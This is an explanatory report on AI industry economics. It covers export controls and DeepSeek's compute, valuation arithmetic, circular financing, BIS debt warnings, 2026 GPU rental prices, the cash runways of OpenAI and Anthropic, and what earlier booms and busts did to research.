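DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of what a Chinese developer could do with few chips. DeepSeek reported training it for about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta had used about 31 million H100-hours, 11 times as many, for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. DeepSeek's model matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek published. If algorithms improve threefold a year, five months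 of progress would have cut the chip-hours needed by a factor of only 1.6. However, DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research and experiments that came before the final training run.

Barnett argues that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China, because Chinese developers already have enough hardware for the experiments that new methods require. The controls could still limit the size of their training runs and the number of customers they can serve.

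The best Chinese models are some months behind the American leaders. Under the proportional rule, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' research compute should be about 20 months behind, if the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year. A much shorter lag would suggest something else is making up for the missing chips. But nobody outside these companies knows exactly how much compute they have. Smugglers bring some restricted chips into China, and Chinese developers can rent others in data centres abroad. Comparing released models may also make the lag look too short, since American labs have stronger models they have not released.

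Chinese developers can also learn from the leaders by reading published research, studying open models and training their own models on the answers of American ones. Of the 17 innovations Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from other organisations. Anthropic evidently thinks such knowledge is valuable even to developers with fewer chips. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the deletions from METR's report partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

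This makes China an imperfect guide to the effects of a general spending cut. A developer that follows others can adopt methods that already work and avoid repeating many failed experiments. If every developer had less compute, the leaders would make fewer discoveries for the rest to copy, so a general cut would probably slow progress more than China's experience suggests.

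## How does data centre spending support startup valuations?

A cut in data centre spending could also leave AI startups with less money by lowering the price investors will pay for their shares. This would hurt labs that turn customers away for lack of computing power and neoclouds that need loans to grow. But startups that rent chips benefit when chips are plentiful and cheap. In most of the market shocks of 2025 and 2026, doubts about demand came first, and fears of lower spending followed.

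### Why slower growth lowers a price

Investors usually value a company by adding up the cash they expect it to earn, with later years counting for less. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write this as:

value today = sum of [cash flow in year t / (1 + r)^t] + final value / (1 + r)^T

Here r is the yearly return investors require, T is the last year they forecast, and the final value stands for everything the company earns after that.

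Suppose a lab has yearly revenue of $50 billion, which investors expect to grow by 50% a year for four years. During those years it reinvests everything it earns. After four years it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and buyers will pay 20 times that profit for the company. Investors require a return of 12% a year.

| Expectation | Revenue after four years | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 50% a year | $253 billion | $804 billion |
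| Revenue grows 35% a year | $166 billion | $528 billion |
| The same, and buyers pay only 15 times profit | $166 billion | $396 billion |
| Revenue grows 50% a year, but investors require 15% | $253 billion | $724 billion |

In the second row, revenue still more than triples, but the company is worth 34% less. In the third, buyers also expect slower growth after the fourth year, and the value falls by half. If a spending cut reduced the lab's revenue by 10% once, and growth then continued as before, the value would fall by just 10%.

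Anthropic's valuation depended on similar assumptions. PitchBook (2026), a data company that tracks private investment, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40–50%. With a margin below 35%, Anthropic would be worth 70–81% less. Anthropic's prospectus later showed that it kept about 85% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, or 66% after partner fees and marketing, as Tom's Hardware calculates. The revenue forecast now looks like the riskier assumption.

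Wang and Chen divide prices into a fundamental part, which reflects expected profits, and a bubble part, which lasts only as long as buyers expect to resell at a higher price. They concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places, including highly valued private model developers and speculative data centre projects. A cut in data centre spending could lower the fundamental part by reducing what a company can sell. It could also burst a bubble simply by making investors doubt that anyone will pay more later.

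### More capacity brings in revenue if customers are waiting

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned $0.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, including compute for research. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08. It had bought its capacity 12–18 months ahead, and demand then grew faster than capacity. For each dollar it spent on serving customers, Anthropic earned about $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later.

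At that average, losing a dollar's worth of serving capacity would cost Anthropic almost $7 of revenue. The real loss would be smaller, because the least profitable customers would go first. But the ratio shows why a lab with a queue of customers would be worth less if its suppliers stopped building data centres. Other companies were also short of compute in early 2026. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia said in April that AI companies could earn more if they had more compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). OpenAI had scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free up computing power for its main services.

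By the end of the year, some companies had more capacity than they could use. A broker told The Information that one well-known AI startup was reselling surplus compute, even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, which carries this account, also reports that total AI spending had stalled, according to data from the payments company Ramp and the model marketplace OpenRouter. Usage had not grown enough to make up for lower prices.

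The average price that companies pay for tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers bill, fell 41% between March and September, according to Ramp data reported by Roytburg (2026) in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Customers would have to use 69% more tokens to keep developers' revenue level. Lower prices do not always mean lower profits, though. Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that its margins had not suffered, because the model was also more efficient.

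A spending cut would do little damage to the revenue of a lab that already has idle chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does not think the industry has reached the point of having idle chips, and considers the world's computing infrastructure badly underbuilt.

### Investors that are also suppliers

AI startups get some of their money from companies that sell chips and cloud services, and then buy those companies' products. This is called circular financing. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI set the pattern for later deals by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026).

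Amazon's investment in Anthropic is an example of how money moves between cloud companies and AI startups. Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024. By February 2026 its stake was reportedly worth $60.6 billion, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). The table is based on the assumptions that Anthropic spent the whole $8 billion on Amazon's cloud and that a third of this was profit for Amazon.

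| Step | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon invests | Pays $8 billion and receives a stake worth $8 billion | Has $8 billion in cash |
| Anthropic buys computing power | Gets the $8 billion back as revenue, but spends $5.3 billion providing the service | Has spent the cash on $8 billion of compute |
| New investors pay more for Anthropic's shares | Has a stake worth $60.6 billion | Can raise more cash for a smaller stake |

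After the first two steps, Amazon has in effect swapped computing power that cost it $5.3 billion for part of Anthropic. It also reports $8 billion more revenue and $2.7 billion more profit, although no customer outside the loop has paid anything. In the third step, Amazon's stake gained $52.6 billion, about 20 times the assumed profit on the computing. That gain depended partly on Amazon's own judgment, because Anthropic's shares had no market price and Amazon valued them with internal models.

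Grogan argues that such deals inflate valuations because each funding round starts from the price of the previous one, and an investor that sells computing power has no reason to ask a startup to use less of it. He wrote in March 2026 that the structure was collapsing. So far it has not collapsed, at least for Anthropic, whose valuation rose from $380 billion in February to the $965 billion that PitchBook analysed. The company went public in November in the largest flotation in history.

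Amazon's money also became less important as Anthropic found more customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was twice what Amazon had invested by February. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, about 14 times that investment. Customers and other investors will have to pay for most of it.

OpenAI relies more on investors. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, it had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. The figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in total, so OpenAI probably paid Microsoft more in 2025 than Microsoft had ever put in. Much of the money must have come from other investors.

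Suppliers can support a customer without paying it cash. In August 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project, which means Nvidia would pay if OpenAI could not. The chipmaker AMD has given OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares, as International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall Hits* explains. OpenAI can use more of the warrants as it installs more AMD chips, so a rise in AMD's share price effectively gives OpenAI a discount on the chips.

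These arrangements may be sound. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told DW that they help companies reach new markets and that he sees no risk to the industry as a whole. Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments thinks the suppliers' strong finances limit the danger for now. He worries more about interest rates, because AI companies expect most of their profits far in the future. The last row of the valuation example shows the effect of a higher required return.

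A supplier with less to sell has less reason to finance its buyers, so a spending cut could reduce such financing. Nvidia has already become more careful with neoclouds. In November it lowered its commitments to them from $36 billion to $32 billion and made the money conditional on their finding other finance first, according to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026).

### What the BIS says about debt and overinvestment

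The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, reports in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025 and also borrowed in less visible ways. In a common arrangement, a hyperscaler and private lenders set up a separate company to build a data centre. That company borrows the money, and the hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease. The lease payments cover the debt payments, and most of the debt never appears in the hyperscaler's accounts.

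The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" and warns that it ties hyperscalers to insurers and private lenders. Trouble could spread if the separate company failed to renew its loans, or if lenders called on the hyperscaler's guarantees.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) says in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that companies usually disclose little about the terms of circular financing deals, and that borrowers may pledge the same asset to several lenders (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). Many data centre leases also have exit clauses. If hyperscalers slowed their spending, construction and engineering firms, chipmakers, AI labs and lenders could all lose income at once. Of these, the construction and engineering firms have the weakest finances.

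The BIS also argues that competition leads companies to invest too much. Each hyperscaler expects only a few firms to dominate the market, so it spends heavily to be one of them. BIS economists modelled this as a contest and found that more competitive pressure reduces the industry's total gain after costs and could turn it into a loss.

A textbook contest model, simpler than the BIS model, shows why. Suppose five firms compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each firm does best by spending $160 billion if the others do the same, so together they spend $800 billion. If the market turns out to be worth only $700 billion, they lose $100 billion between them.

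If all five halved their budgets, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and together they would save $400 billion. If only one firm halved its budget, its chance would fall from 20% to 11%, and its expected gain from $40 billion to $31 billion. A general cut could therefore make hyperscalers more valuable, although none of them wants to cut first and chipmakers and builders would lose sales.

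The BIS compares the AI boom with the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, which both involved real technologies but still ended in recessions. It does not go as far as calling AI a bubble. It says a bust might begin when disappointing returns frighten lenders, which would then cause spending to fall. Startup valuations would probably be falling by that point anyway.

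### How investors react to bigger budgets

Hyperscalers can see their own order books, so investors can take a bigger spending plan as a sign that demand is strong. For several years investors rewarded such plans as long as revenue kept rising. But on July 23, 2026, Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% after the company raised its spending plan for the year to as much as $205 billion. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) reports that Alphabet's cloud revenue had risen 82%, far more than analysts expected. However, its free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2004.

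News of higher spending lowered Alphabet's share price, but how much of the fall it caused is less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) reports that Alphabet also missed forecasts for its adjusted earnings. The shares were down only about 2% in the first hours after the results. Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026) found no clear single reason for the fall. An index of seven big technology companies, including Alphabet, fell 4.8% on the same day, so investors were not worried about Alphabet alone.

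The main index of chip companies lost 17% between the start of July and the 26th, after doubling in the first half of the year. It should have risen if investors had believed the higher budgets would last. Fund manager Jason Lemire predicted an "AI winter" because he thought chipmakers, especially those selling memory, could not keep their profit margins so high.

A smaller hyperscaler budget would not necessarily hurt startups either. Investors might welcome it as thrift, particularly if the company reported full data centres and strong orders. They would be more worried if the company said customers were buying less.

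### Chip rents in 2026

The supply of chips also affects startups through rental prices. Supply is nearly fixed in the short run, so rents rise when demand grows and fall when many new chips arrive at once.

GPU rents rose for most of 2026. An hour on an H100 cost just under $2 in January and close to $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The newer B200 rose from just under $5 to $5.50–5.80. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using figures from the data company Ornn, found increases by the autumn of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that every chip in the comparison rented for more than it would have if its price had declined steadily over six years. Both sets of figures show rents rising, but they differ on how much the B200's rent rose.

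Rents for some Nvidia chips fell in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which details that report, an executive at one AI company said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks. Another company's chief executive had signed leases at up to 20% below October's average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of those present wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

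Broader measures show a smaller fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips dropped 10% in November, the first monthly decline for many contracts. International Business Times' *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes Elon Musk as saying prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for large blocks with fast connections. Musk has an interest in high prices because his company SpaceX rents out such blocks, although he was also trying to rent more chips himself. According to World Journal, TechCrunch reported in early December that the main rent indexes were still fairly stable. These indexes mostly cover neoclouds, which own a small part of the world's AI chips.

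Customers who can tolerate interruptions pay much less. The neocloud Nebius sells unused capacity at prices that can change every 15 minutes, and can take the machines back whenever someone offers more. *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026) compares the average price over 30 days with the list price:

| Nvidia chip | List price, per hour | Average price for spare capacity, per hour | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
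| B300 | $9.50 | $6.03 | 37% |
| B200 | $8.50 | $3.12 | 63% |
| H200 | $5.40 | $1.56 | 71% |
| H100 | $4.50 | $1.34 | 70% |

One evening in early December, the B300 rented for $1.00 an hour in Britain and $17.10 in another European region, so a shortage in one place and idle chips in another can go unnoticed in a world total. The newest chips have kept their price best, while spare B200s and H200s were 20–24% cheaper in the latest week than over the month.

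### Who gains and who loses

A change in chip rents affects owners and users in opposite ways. Suppose a startup has $100 million of revenue and spends $40 million on renting chips and $50 million on everything else, leaving a profit of $10 million. If rents fall by 30%, its profit more than doubles to $22 million. If they rise by 50%, it loses $10 million.

A neocloud might earn $100 million in rent and have $90 million of costs, mostly for chips it has already bought. If rents fall by 30% on all its contracts, it loses $20 million. Long contracts delay the change in rents for both the neocloud and the startup. The startup may also have to pass some of its savings on to customers, because its competitors get cheaper chips too.

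Rising GPU rents were a problem for small companies in 2026. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that customers renewing one-year contracts for H100s faced increases of 50–70%. Some signed up for three years to protect themselves, which will prove a bad deal if rents keep falling. The startup Scogo, whose AI agents monitor customers' systems around the clock, had not included the cost of running the agents in its earlier contracts.

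Whether a spending cut helps or hurts a company depends on what caused the cut:

| Company | Finance or permits dry up, but demand stays strong | Demand weakens, then spending falls | Chips become plentiful while demand keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with customers waiting | Sells less than planned, but can raise prices | Loses its queue and then some of its growth | Serves more customers at lower cost |
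| Neocloud | Earns more on existing chips, but cannot expand | Earns less and may struggle to repay its loans | Fills more chips, but earns less on each |
| Startup that rents chips | Pays more | Pays less, but may also sell less | Pays less |

The first column shows that high rents are not enough to support a neocloud's share price. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply in the autumn while rents were rising, because investors doubted that companies with so much debt could earn an adequate return. By early December both were about 65% below their peaks. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18% in late November, Waters reports, so new borrowing on its own credit would be very expensive. It was arranging a cheaper $4.5 billion loan, backed by chips and a contract with Meta.

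Hyperscalers can also replace neoclouds with capacity of their own. CNBC reported in November that Microsoft was reducing its neocloud suppliers to a few important ones and building more capacity itself, according to Waters. The other neoclouds could lose business even if Microsoft's total spending did not fall.

### Which came first, the doubts or the cuts?

The best-known shock came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value, although no hyperscaler had cut its budget. Investors sold because R1 seemed to need very little compute and they expected AI developers to need fewer chips. The rise in spending since then has proved them wrong.

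Startup valuations did not fall with Nvidia's share price. In March 2025 Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, more than three times its value in February 2024. A funding round is hard to compare with one day's share prices, and investors may have agreed on the terms earlier. But the fear that labs would buy fewer chips evidently did not stop investors from paying more for a stake in Anthropic.

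Similarly, in December 2025, Oracle and CoreWeave had lost market value because shareholders doubted their data centre plans, while OpenAI was seeking up to $100 billion at a valuation of as much as $830 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s new fundraising round*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026. Investors were evidently willing to judge OpenAI separately from the indebted companies building the data centres it would use.

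OpenAI's next round has gone less well. In September 2026 it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it has since lowered those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. The amount fell by a third and the valuation by 11%, so the weaker market has reduced the money on offer much more than the price. Some analysts think the price will have to fall further, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

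Investors' reported complaints were mainly about OpenAI itself. It had lost about $13.5 billion from operations in a single quarter, and critics questioned how it presented its revenue and spending commitments. Anthropic's flotation also let investors buy shares in another frontier lab. Investors had general doubts about returns on AI investment too, but none of the reported reasons was a fall in data centre spending. Weaker investor demand is more likely to reduce data centre spending than the reverse, because a lab that raises less money can pay for less compute.

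The December 4 sell-off also began with news about OpenAI's revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Most of the shortfall came from a weak start for its GPT-6.2 model, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. OpenAI replied that its revenue rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and its advertising sales were growing fast.

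Shares in AI computing suppliers fell the same day. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* reports morning losses of about 8% for Nvidia and AMD, 7% for Broadcom and 11% for CoreWeave. Slower sales at one lab made investors expect smaller orders for chips and data centres, although nobody had reported a cut. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* notes that the missed target does not prove chip orders have weakened.

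The fall had other causes besides OpenAI. Reports that Nvidia would delay a quarterly filing hurt its shares, and investors were also reacting to weak employment figures and a possible rise in interest rates. They were already nervous. According to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*, Nvidia had lost a quarter of its value in November during a national security scandal in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned 11 days later.

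Investors distinguish between labs. Anthropic's shares, for example, rose 11% on November 27, two days after SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut some chip rents by up to 35%. Waters attributes the rise to a growing belief that Anthropic would win customers from OpenAI. The rise could also reflect the lower rents, which would help a lab that has to buy extra capacity at short notice. One day's trading in a rising market is not enough to separate the two explanations.

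### Separating spending from demand

Venture capital figures are weak evidence that data centre spending attracts money to startups, because venture investors and hyperscalers both spend in the expectation that customers will buy more AI. Lichtenberg reports that AI now receives 87% of venture funding. That share leaves startups in general very exposed to a change in investors' mood.

India's figures are slightly more informative because its startups faced sharply higher chip rents. Mint reports that funding for companies built around AI rose from $1.5 billion in 2025 to $1.9 billion in 2026, while the number of deals fell from 205 to 99, so the average deal grew from about $7 million to $19 million. Expensive chips may have favoured startups that could already afford them. But investors were also wary of paying for long chip contracts while models changed so quickly, and they may simply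 have preferred larger companies.

Event studies can be more precise because they compare a share's movement after some news with that of the whole market. On December 4, for example, AMD fell nearly 8% and the Nasdaq index about 2%, so the market's fall does not explain roughly six percentage points of AMD's drop. Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of spending, because the news about OpenAI changed expectations of both AI sales and chip orders.

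A better test would be a spending cut unrelated to demand, such as one caused by an unexpected ban on data centre construction. If capacity supports valuations, labs with customers waiting and startups that rent chips should both lose value. Companies that own plenty of working chips should do better than those still waiting for buildings. Private companies are hard to include because their valuations change only when they raise money, often many months apart. Anthropic's shares have traded daily since November, so a study of the next such ban could include at least one frontier lab.

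## Would lower valuations slow AI research?

A fall in valuations slows research only at developers that need new money and can no longer raise it on acceptable terms. Anthropic and the labs inside Google and Meta could probably continue their research for years after a crash. OpenAI has enough money for about two years, while a small startup may depend on its next funding round.

### How a lower price reaches a lab

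When investors trade shares with each other, the company gets nothing. Anthropic sold new shares at $83 in November, and it would keep that money even if the price fell to $40 the next day. A lower price affects a lab when it sells more shares, borrows, or pays its staff in shares.

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI has to sell about 1.6% of itself to raise $20 billion. If its valuation halved, it could sell 3.2% for the same $20 billion, or sell 1.6% and raise only $10 billion. Existing shareholders would dislike either option, but neither would stop OpenAI's research.

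The greater danger is that investors stop buying. By November 6 OpenAI had received $11 billion of the $20 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has since given investors more time. An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested in OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026).

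When Anthropic went public, the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October. The company still sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its target range, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A weak market evidently does not stop every lab from raising money. But more than a fifth of the money Anthropic raised came from a private sale to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four chip companies, listed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. These companies supply the AI industry, so they might have less to invest if their own sales fell.

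OpenAI could also lose money that investors have already promised. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, Amazon agreed in March to invest $50 billion. It will pay $35 billion of that only if OpenAI goes public or achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A slump that kept OpenAI off the stock market would probably delay the $35 billion.

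Lenders care about share prices because a company with valuable shares can sell some to repay its debts. Anthropic's bonds have a rating of BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its riskier debt yields about 8.5%, according to thezvi. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. On $100 billion of debt, one extra percentage point of interest costs $1 billion a year, about 2.5% of Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate. A lab could afford that, but it would find it harder to replace lenders who refused to lend.

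Share-based pay also links valuations to research. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion by an adjusted measure and about $13.5 billion including shares given to staff. OpenAI therefore seems to pay staff about $2.6 billion a quarter in shares, or 0.8% of the company a year at its current valuation. If the valuation halved, giving staff shares of the same value would take 1.7% of the company a year. If staff lost faith in the shares and wanted cash instead, OpenAI's yearly cash needs would rise by almost a quarter.

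Researchers who already hold shares would lose the most, and a rival whose share price had not fallen could hire them more easily. If the whole industry's shares fell together, these researchers would have fewer attractive places to go. Google might gain recruits from the startups, because most of its value comes from advertising and other established businesses.

Startups that run out of money close or are sold. One commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay about what a crash would mean for AI safety campaigners, expects stronger companies to buy failing labs to get their staff, and thinks Microsoft might absorb OpenAI. Much of the research would continue after such a sale, but the new owner would decide how much to spend on it.

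### How long the money would last

OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities after the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Investors had promised it $122 billion in March but had paid only part of that. Nvidia and SoftBank are each paying $30 billion in three instalments, and OpenAI already had about $40 billion before the round, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI lands record $110 billion investment backed by Nvidia, Amazon, and SoftBank*. So only about $35 billion of the new money can have arrived by the end of March. About $50 billion was still to come, excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

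OpenAI therefore had about $123 billion available, enough to cover an operating loss of $10.9 billion a quarter for almost three years. But operating losses are a poor guide to how fast a company uses cash. In the first quarter OpenAI lost $9.3 billion from operations but used only $3.7 billion of cash, partly because it paid staff $2.3 billion in shares. It expects to use $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast, which means an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters.

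On these figures, OpenAI will start 2027 with about $93 billion, counting all the instalments and the $11 billion from November. It expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. The best guide to later years is a July forecast, described in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. If that total still holds, OpenAI will burn about $64 billion a year from 2028 and run out of cash that autumn.

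In 2028, OpenAI would need about $140 billion more to reach the end of 2030. Raising that much would mean selling 11% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 22% at half that valuation and 45% at a quarter of it. A lower valuation could therefore hurt OpenAI much more in 2028 than now.

Anthropic is much richer. It raised $91.6 billion in its public share sale and $26.0 billion in the private one, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). With the cash and investments it held in June, that makes about $250 billion before fees. It is not using up this money yet, since its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating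 loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

However, Anthropic's bills are about to grow. Half of its $895.4 billion in commitments, about $107 billion a year, falls due before December 2030. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue was $68 billion a year and its non-compute costs, excluding donation charges, were about $22 billion. If both stayed at those levels and Anthropic bought no compute beyond its commitments, it would need about $61 billion a year from its reserves.

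| Lab | Assumption about revenue | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Triples to $105 billion in 2027, as the company forecasts | Autumn 2028 |
| OpenAI | Doubles to $70 billion in 2027, with the same costs | Early 2028 |
| Anthropic | Stays at the third-quarter rate | Late 2030 |
| Anthropic | Falls to half that rate | Mid-2029 |

These dates hold only if neither company raises more money or cuts its costs. Both could do so, and Anthropic could cut some of its costs by ending its SpaceXAI contract.

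OpenAI might have more trouble adjusting because it rents nearly everything it uses, so it has few data centres or chips of its own to sell or borrow against. It had no debt in June and was spending only $46 million a quarter on capex, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Having no debt protects it from lenders demanding their money back.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs do not have to sell shares to outsiders. Google plans to spend about $200 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, more than four times the cash OpenAI expects to use. If Google's share price halved, its advertising and cloud customers would still pay it as much. Meta's share structure gives Mark Zuckerberg control of the company, so he could keep funding AI research even if other shareholders objected. SpaceXAI's owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion when it went public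 in June.

A fall in startup valuations would still show up in the big companies' accounts. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were together worth about $306 billion at the price of Anthropic's share sale. If Anthropic's share price halved, the two companies would lose about $153 billion on paper, but neither has to sell its stake to pay for research. A fall in their own operating cash flow would matter far more, because they now spend almost all of it on capex.

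### What a lab short of cash would cut

A lab short of chips can turn customers away to protect its research, but a lab short of money needs those customers, and research is the large expense it can cut without immediately losing revenue. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that AI companies can cut training and research at short notice, whereas the data centres that serve customers cost more and take years to pay for themselves. On this view, a crash would mostly hurt cloud companies.

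OpenAI's accounts show how much a lab could save by cutting research. It spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.8 billion in 2024, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. That was more than its revenue of $13.1 billion. Even if it had spent nothing on research and development, it would have had an operating loss of $1.7 billion.

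In practice it could not have saved the whole amount. About $10.6 billion of the research budget went to Microsoft, presumably for computing power, and a lab has to keep paying for compute under long contracts whether or not it runs experiments. It could use the chips to serve more customers instead, if there were enough demand. A lab that stopped all research would soon have an outdated model and lose customers, so it would probably drop its most speculative projects first and keep working on its next model.

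### What earlier booms did to research

Economists have found that research at young companies depends on the stock market much more than research at established ones. In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) studied 1,347 listed US technology firms from 1990 to 2004. They estimated how each firm's research spending changed with its cash flow and the money it raised from new shares, while accounting for its sales and earlier research spending.

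Both sources of money had a large effect on research spending at firms that had been public for 15 years or less, and no significant effect at older ones. Company-funded research in the US rose from 1.4% of GDP in 1994 to 1.9% in 2000, then fell to about 1.7%. By the paper's estimates, changes in the finance available to young technology firms could explain about three-quarters of that rise and fall.

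This is the best evidence that lower valuations would reduce AI research, but it has two weaknesses. First, investors buy more shares when they expect good research opportunities, and those opportunities would also lead firms to spend more on research. The contrast between young and old firms makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Second, the firms in the study had little to offer lenders as security, because most of their research budgets went on people. AI research uses a lot of chips, which lenders do accept as security, so AI companies can borrow against them, an option that software firms in the 1990s mostly lacked.

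A boom also changes which ideas get money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, followed about 12,000 US startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded when many other startups were getting money were less likely to go public, but the ones that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and more patent citations. Investors seem to have backed riskier and more original companies when money was plentiful.

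To check whether the money itself had an effect, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised a year or two earlier. Pension funds and similar investors often put money into buyouts and venture capital together, so funding for both tends to rise at the same time, whether or not startups have better ideas. The results were in the same direction. A crash could therefore leave some unusual approaches to AI without the funding they would have received in a boom, including ones that might need less compute.

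In *Financial Distancing*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) found the matching pattern in downturns. Among patents from 1976 to 2017, those for venture-backed firms' inventions during recessions received fewer citations, were less original and had weaker links to basic science. In the first two months of the Covid pandemic in the US, early-stage venture investment fell by 38%, while late-stage investment changed little.

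OpenAI and Anthropic are young but closer to late-stage companies, and Google and Meta resemble the older firms in the study of the 1990s. These results therefore imply that the damage would be greatest at small AI startups. How much that would slow development of the best models depends on how many important ideas come from outside the large labs. Patents and citations cannot be used to measure this, because AI researchers publish many of their methods without patenting them and labs keep others secret.

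### The telecom bust

The telecom boom of the late 1990s shows that a technology can keep spreading while its investors lose nearly everything. Companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about tenfold a year. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* reports that the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noticed at the time that traffic was only doubling each year. Over four years, tenfold annual growth multiplies traffic by 10,000, while yearly doubling multiplies it by 16, so a network sized for the forecast would have had over 600 times the capacity it needed.

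Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their value. US telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and the price of capacity on some busy routes, such as London to New York, fell by around 90%. Internet traffic kept growing throughout. New web companies got cheap bandwidth and could hire skilled developers for less than during the boom.

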